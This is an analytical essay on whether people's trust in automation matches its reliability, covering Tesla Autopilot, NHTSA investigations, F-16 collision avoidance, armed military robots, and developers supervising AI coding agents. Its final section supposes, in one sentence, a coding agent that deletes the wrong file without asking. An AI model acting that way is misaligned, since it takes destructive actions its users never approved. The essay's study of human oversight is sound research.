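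Holthausen's scale is based on Hoff and Bashir's account, in which situational trust depends on context, so it may not isolate the judgement that Endsley describes. People who have just watched a car nearly fail are also reacting to what they saw. To test whether people can predict how the car will perform, researchers would have to question them before it reached the roadworks, then compare their answers with how often it copes with roadworks. They could use the scale to collect the answers, but they would also need data on the car's performance.

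### Whether people know how aware they are

Anyone supervising a machine also has to judge their own awareness of the situation. A driver who has lost track of the traffic needs to notice this before deciding whether to let the car keep driving. In Endsley's meta-analysis, self-rated awareness was barely related to objective measures, which suggests that many drivers will not notice.

In the best-known objective measure of situation awareness, devised by Endsley, researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask questions with right and wrong answers, such as which car is closest and what it will do next. With self-ratings, people score their own awareness on a scale, usually at the end. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Most of the studies that compared the usual self-rating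 with objective questions found no significant correlation between them. Self-ratings tended to follow confidence and workload instead. In one study, people who rated their awareness higher were more confident in their answers but less accurate.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives several reasons for this disconnect. People get little feedback on what they have missed and do not know what information they lack. Awareness is also only loosely linked to results. A driver who reads an email for twenty seconds on an empty road will nearly always find that nothing has happened. Each safe trip then seems to confirm that the driver was paying enough attention.

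Moens and colleagues covered 14 reviews, but only one had evidence on whether self-ratings are valid, so the large number of studies adds less support than it seems to. The comparison also depends on the objective questions measuring awareness well. In another meta-analysis, Endsley found that her freezing method detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies. Critics object that she selected and scored results by statistical significance, which can make a method look better than it is if researchers tend not to publish failures.

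A rating given after a trial also cannot show what someone felt during it. A driver might notice their attention slipping in time to look up, yet summarize the whole drive poorly an hour later. But designers have no good reason to count on drivers noticing in time, and an instruction to take over "when in doubt" depends on people feeling doubt at the right moments.

### What Tesla drivers report

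Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car in front, while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months, recording problems with the automation and assessing her own situation awareness. In her account, published in 2017, she reports that her awareness became more variable. It sometimes improved because she could look around more when she wasn't steering, but at other times complacency, weak engagement and poor information about what Autopilot was doing made it worse. She also got confused about which mode the car was in and encountered unexpected interactions between modes.

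One expert's diary can show that these problems occur and suggest how they arise, but not how common they are. She also assessed her own awareness, and her later meta-analysis gives reason to be wary of such self-assessments.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected a larger set of accounts for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* by interviewing 103 Tesla users in 2022. Of these, 82% also had access to Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that could drive on city streets under constant supervision. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The table shows how many users raised each of several main themes.

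| Theme | People who mentioned it (of 103) |
|---|---|
| Autopilot reduces workload | 73 |
| Using Autopilot on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 |
| Autopilot improves situation awareness | 47 |
| Complacency with Autopilot | 46 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta increases workload | 25 |
| Over-reliance on Autopilot | 22 |
| Mind-wandering or driving while fatigued with Autopilot | 15 |

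Endsley cites the third and fourth rows as 46% and 45% of drivers. She argues that the drivers' belief in better awareness was at odds with the complacency they reported, although she accepts that awareness could be better at some times and worse at others. The two groups total 93 of the 103 drivers, so they could have had no members in common, and we can't conclude from the percentages alone that any individual driver gave contradictory reports. The questions were also mostly open-ended, so a driver who never mentioned complacency may have been complacent without noticing, or may have talked about something else.

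One researcher sorted the comments into themes. The participants came from online Tesla communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Enthusiasts may know the system's limits better than most owners, or forgive its faults more easily.

Individual drivers' accounts of their reliance are more revealing than the totals. One took their eyes off the road for a couple of minutes at a time, but generally only on straight roads with a clear view far ahead. This judgement about the situation has a causal basis, since fewer things can go wrong on such roads. Another worked on a laptop while the car drove along an empty country road. When the car entered a small town where the speed limit dropped by 25 miles an hour, the driver did not notice, and a police officer pulled them over. Autopilot may well have been reliable on the country road, but the driver stopped watching for the point at which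 their judgement of it would no longer apply.

Some of the drivers interviewed relied on Autopilot more when they were tired, distracted or driving in bad weather, and one mentioned using it after "a few too many drinks". They were comparing the car with their own reduced ability, as situational trust seems to require. But Autopilot needs a supervisor, and they were relying on it more when they were less fit to supervise. Bad weather can also impair the car's cameras. The drivers needed to know whether a tired person is safer driving without Autopilot or supervising it, and the interviews have no data on that.

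Many drivers relaxed with Tesla's Autopilot but monitored Full Self-Driving Beta closely. One had to override the Beta 43 times in an 11-mile round trip. Some said they were readier to take over from the less reliable system, as Endsley's automation conundrum predicts. Since they were comparing different systems on different roads, reliability may not have been the only reason for the difference.

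Surveys add little here. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers how much they trusted such cars to keep their speed and distance, and the average was 4.41 out of 5. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* also reports high trust in Autopilot among Tesla drivers. That 4.41 average, or an even higher one, may be justified for keeping distance on a motorway, so we can't call it overtrust without knowing how often the cars fail at that task.

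None of these accounts shows that weak causal reasoning made the cars fail. One driver, who was chatting to a passenger when the car ran over a large block of Styrofoam, thought the car had not detected it. A detection failure would explain the incident without any error in causal reasoning, and the interviews did not examine how the software worked.

### What crash investigations can establish

Investigators have better evidence that a system failed, because crashes leave records. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas struck emergency vehicles at the roadside, and counted 956 crashes in its analysis. It set many of them aside, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 that it could not classify. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA says that a common pattern was an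 inattentive driver failing to intervene when the car met something that Autopilot could not detect or respond to.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, concluding that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave them. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

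This is the closest thing to an official finding of miscalibrated trust, but crashes are a poor basis for estimating how often trust is wrong. Suppose Autopilot meets 1,000 obstacles it cannot handle, and drivers brake in time for 990 of them. The over-reliance rate is then 1%, but investigators see only the other ten cases, and in all of them the driver relied on the car when it was failing. Crash records also don't show what a driver believed. A driver looking at a phone may have expected the car to stop for a parked fire engine, or may never have considered whether it would.

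Crash counts are even less informative about under-reliance. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas braked suddenly at speed with nothing in the lane ahead. It closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that it had not ruled out a defect. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that false alarms like these commonly lead people to stop using automation. If some drivers switched off a system that would have prevented a later crash, a count of Autopilot failures would not include that crash.

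Tesla's remedy was to recall about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 for a software update meant to strengthen warnings to drivers and reduce confusion about modes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the recall's effect on the same day it published its conclusions. Better warnings might make drivers watch the road without helping them predict where Autopilot will fail. Drivers would still be safer, because if they are attentive they can brake for an obstacle even if they didn't expect the car to miss it.

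More recent investigations cover Full Self-Driving, and one directly concerns situational trust. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began examining how the system responds to reduced visibility. According to Electrek, the agency has since upgraded this to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. It focuses on the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras.

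A driver can see fog but cannot tell how much it reduces the car's cameras' view of the road, and glare that barely bothers a person may badly affect a camera. Endsley proposes displaying the car's current ability to the driver. The danger is that if the car does not detect the problem itself, the display would falsely reassure the driver.

In another investigation, opened in 2025, NHTSA asks whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond. Some reports describe Full Self-Driving changing into a lane of oncoming traffic with little notice. Knowing that the system sometimes does this would help a driver decide whether to switch it on, but would not help much once the car had begun to turn.

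NHTSA explains the Autopilot crashes in terms of what the software could detect and how it engaged drivers, and did not test whether the software had a causal model. A system could miss a parked fire engine because it learned a shortcut, because its cameras could not pick the vehicle out, or because of a deliberate design choice. In each case, drivers would have much the same difficulty judging when to rely on it.

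### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Trust is easier to study when a system does only one thing. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which is no use to a pilot who has passed out under high acceleration or cannot tell which way is up.

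An automatic takeover creates a different risk, because pilots would turn off a system that intervened so early that it interfered with low flying. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. Pilots also rated their anxiety each time, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The designers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between when a takeover stops being annoying and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. If pilots stopped objecting two seconds before that last moment, for example, the system would have two seconds in which to act.

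Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of the system, Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in flight tests. Two arrowheads on the head-up display moved towards each other as the ground approached, so the pilots could anticipate a takeover, and the system then flew the same manoeuvre they had been trained to fly.

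These are good reasons for trust, but they do not establish that the pilots' trust was calibrated, because Lyons and colleagues give no estimates by the pilots to compare with the system's record. They also use 98% both for the share of past accidents that the designers hoped to prevent and for a level of reliability that the system approached. A system that would have prevented 98% of past accidents could still prevent a smaller share of new ones if pilots changed how they flew. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always step in might fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go.

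Auto-GCAS's narrow task removes most of the difficulty of situational trust. Pilots mainly decide whether to leave the system on, and a sound opinion of one function is nearly enough for that. They do not have to accept or reject each takeover, which an unconscious pilot could not do. The system must still predict the effect of an intervention, because it has to calculate whether the aircraft will clear the ground if it pulls up now. But engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls and can test the prediction in flight. Drivers have no comparable way to calculate whether a car will recognise an unfamiliar object in the road.

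### Soldiers and armed robots

The US Defense Department set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. As part of its work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing. The soldiers worked with armed drones, armed four-legged robots, and AI mission-planning software. Researchers spent a month with some of them, recording how they planned and fought simulated battles.

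Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from studies of civilians or of young military personnel with little operational experience. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding casualties on their own side. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into four groups. Three made sense: whether the device followed the mission plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and attributed part of the problem to confusing questions that asked two things at once.

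One of the live events comes close to testing calibration. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds on targets, and some groups' drones were more successful than others'. If the groups with more successful drones also trusted them more, that would be evidence that soldiers respond to reliability. It could show that they can tell one situation from another only if the drones' success also varied with something the soldiers could see, such as wind or darkness. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. In a separate exercise, only four of the six soldiers using a weaponised robot aligned its sights and completed a round of practice before it malfunctioned.

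The team was still analysing its data in 2025 and had not reported whether soldiers' trust matched what the weapons could do. All three drones broke, which would have given soldiers good reason to trust them less even if they had no opinion about how the drones reasoned.

Some military writers have drawn lessons from cars. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of whom are serving US officers, argue that armed forces should monitor operators as well as the AI, teach them how people come to overtrust machines, and introduce new systems gradually. Their paper is a commentary without measurements, and they assume that soldiers will behave much as Tesla owners do. But soldiers train for longer and work under commanders who can restrict where a system operates. Monitoring operators still seems sensible, because an instructor can see whether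 someone is watching the screen without measuring their trust.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Researchers rarely know both what people believed about an AI and how it affected their work, but a trial in software development measured both. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

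Because the tools were randomly assigned, the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is hard to dismiss, at least for these 16 people. But the developers were estimating an average. They could have been wrong about the average and still have known which tasks suited the AI, or the reverse, and the headline figures do not show how well they could tell tasks apart. They were also judging speed, not whether a particular piece of code was correct.

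How much a tool affects one's own work is a causal question. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. They have to imagine the comparison, and may assume the work went faster because it felt easier. Months of practice would not necessarily correct the mistake, because they would still not see how long each task would have taken without AI. The trial therefore tested people's causal judgement, but it did not establish that poor causal reasoning by the AI slowed them down.

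METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. It decided to change the study's design.

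If AI now speeds these developers up by about a fifth, their belief from early 2025 has come true without their judgement improving. A change in the system can make trust better or worse calibrated, and a developer who relied only on how the work felt might not notice either shift.

### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents, which edit and run software themselves, have made supervision a larger part of developers' work. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

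Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not interrupt it less. They may have changed how they supervise: with approvals turned off, they can't refuse a bad step before it happens, so they can only interrupt the agent. They may also have learned to recognize the first signs of trouble. However, the comparison is partly between different people, and those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

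The rate of interruptions cannot show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 9 turns out of 100. One user interrupts in exactly those 9 turns. Another interrupts in 9 turns picked at random, and on average catches fewer than one of the turns that went wrong. Both users interrupt in 9% of turns, even though the first has almost perfect situational trust and the second has none.

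The same uncertainty applies to the agent's own caution. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This could save users from having to spot every problem, provided that the agent asks when it is about to make a mistake. The rate alone doesn't show whether it does, because an agent that asks about trivial choices and then deletes the wrong file without asking would also have a high rate.

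Coding agents leave better evidence than cars or armed robots do, because a project's records show which tests failed and which changes someone later undid. A company could match those records with when users approved or interrupted the work to measure over-reliance and under-reliance for different kinds of task. It could also separate an agent's errors in reading a file from its errors in predicting how a change would affect the rest of the program. The prediction errors would be evidence of weak causal reasoning, and the company could check whether users catch them less often than the reading errors.
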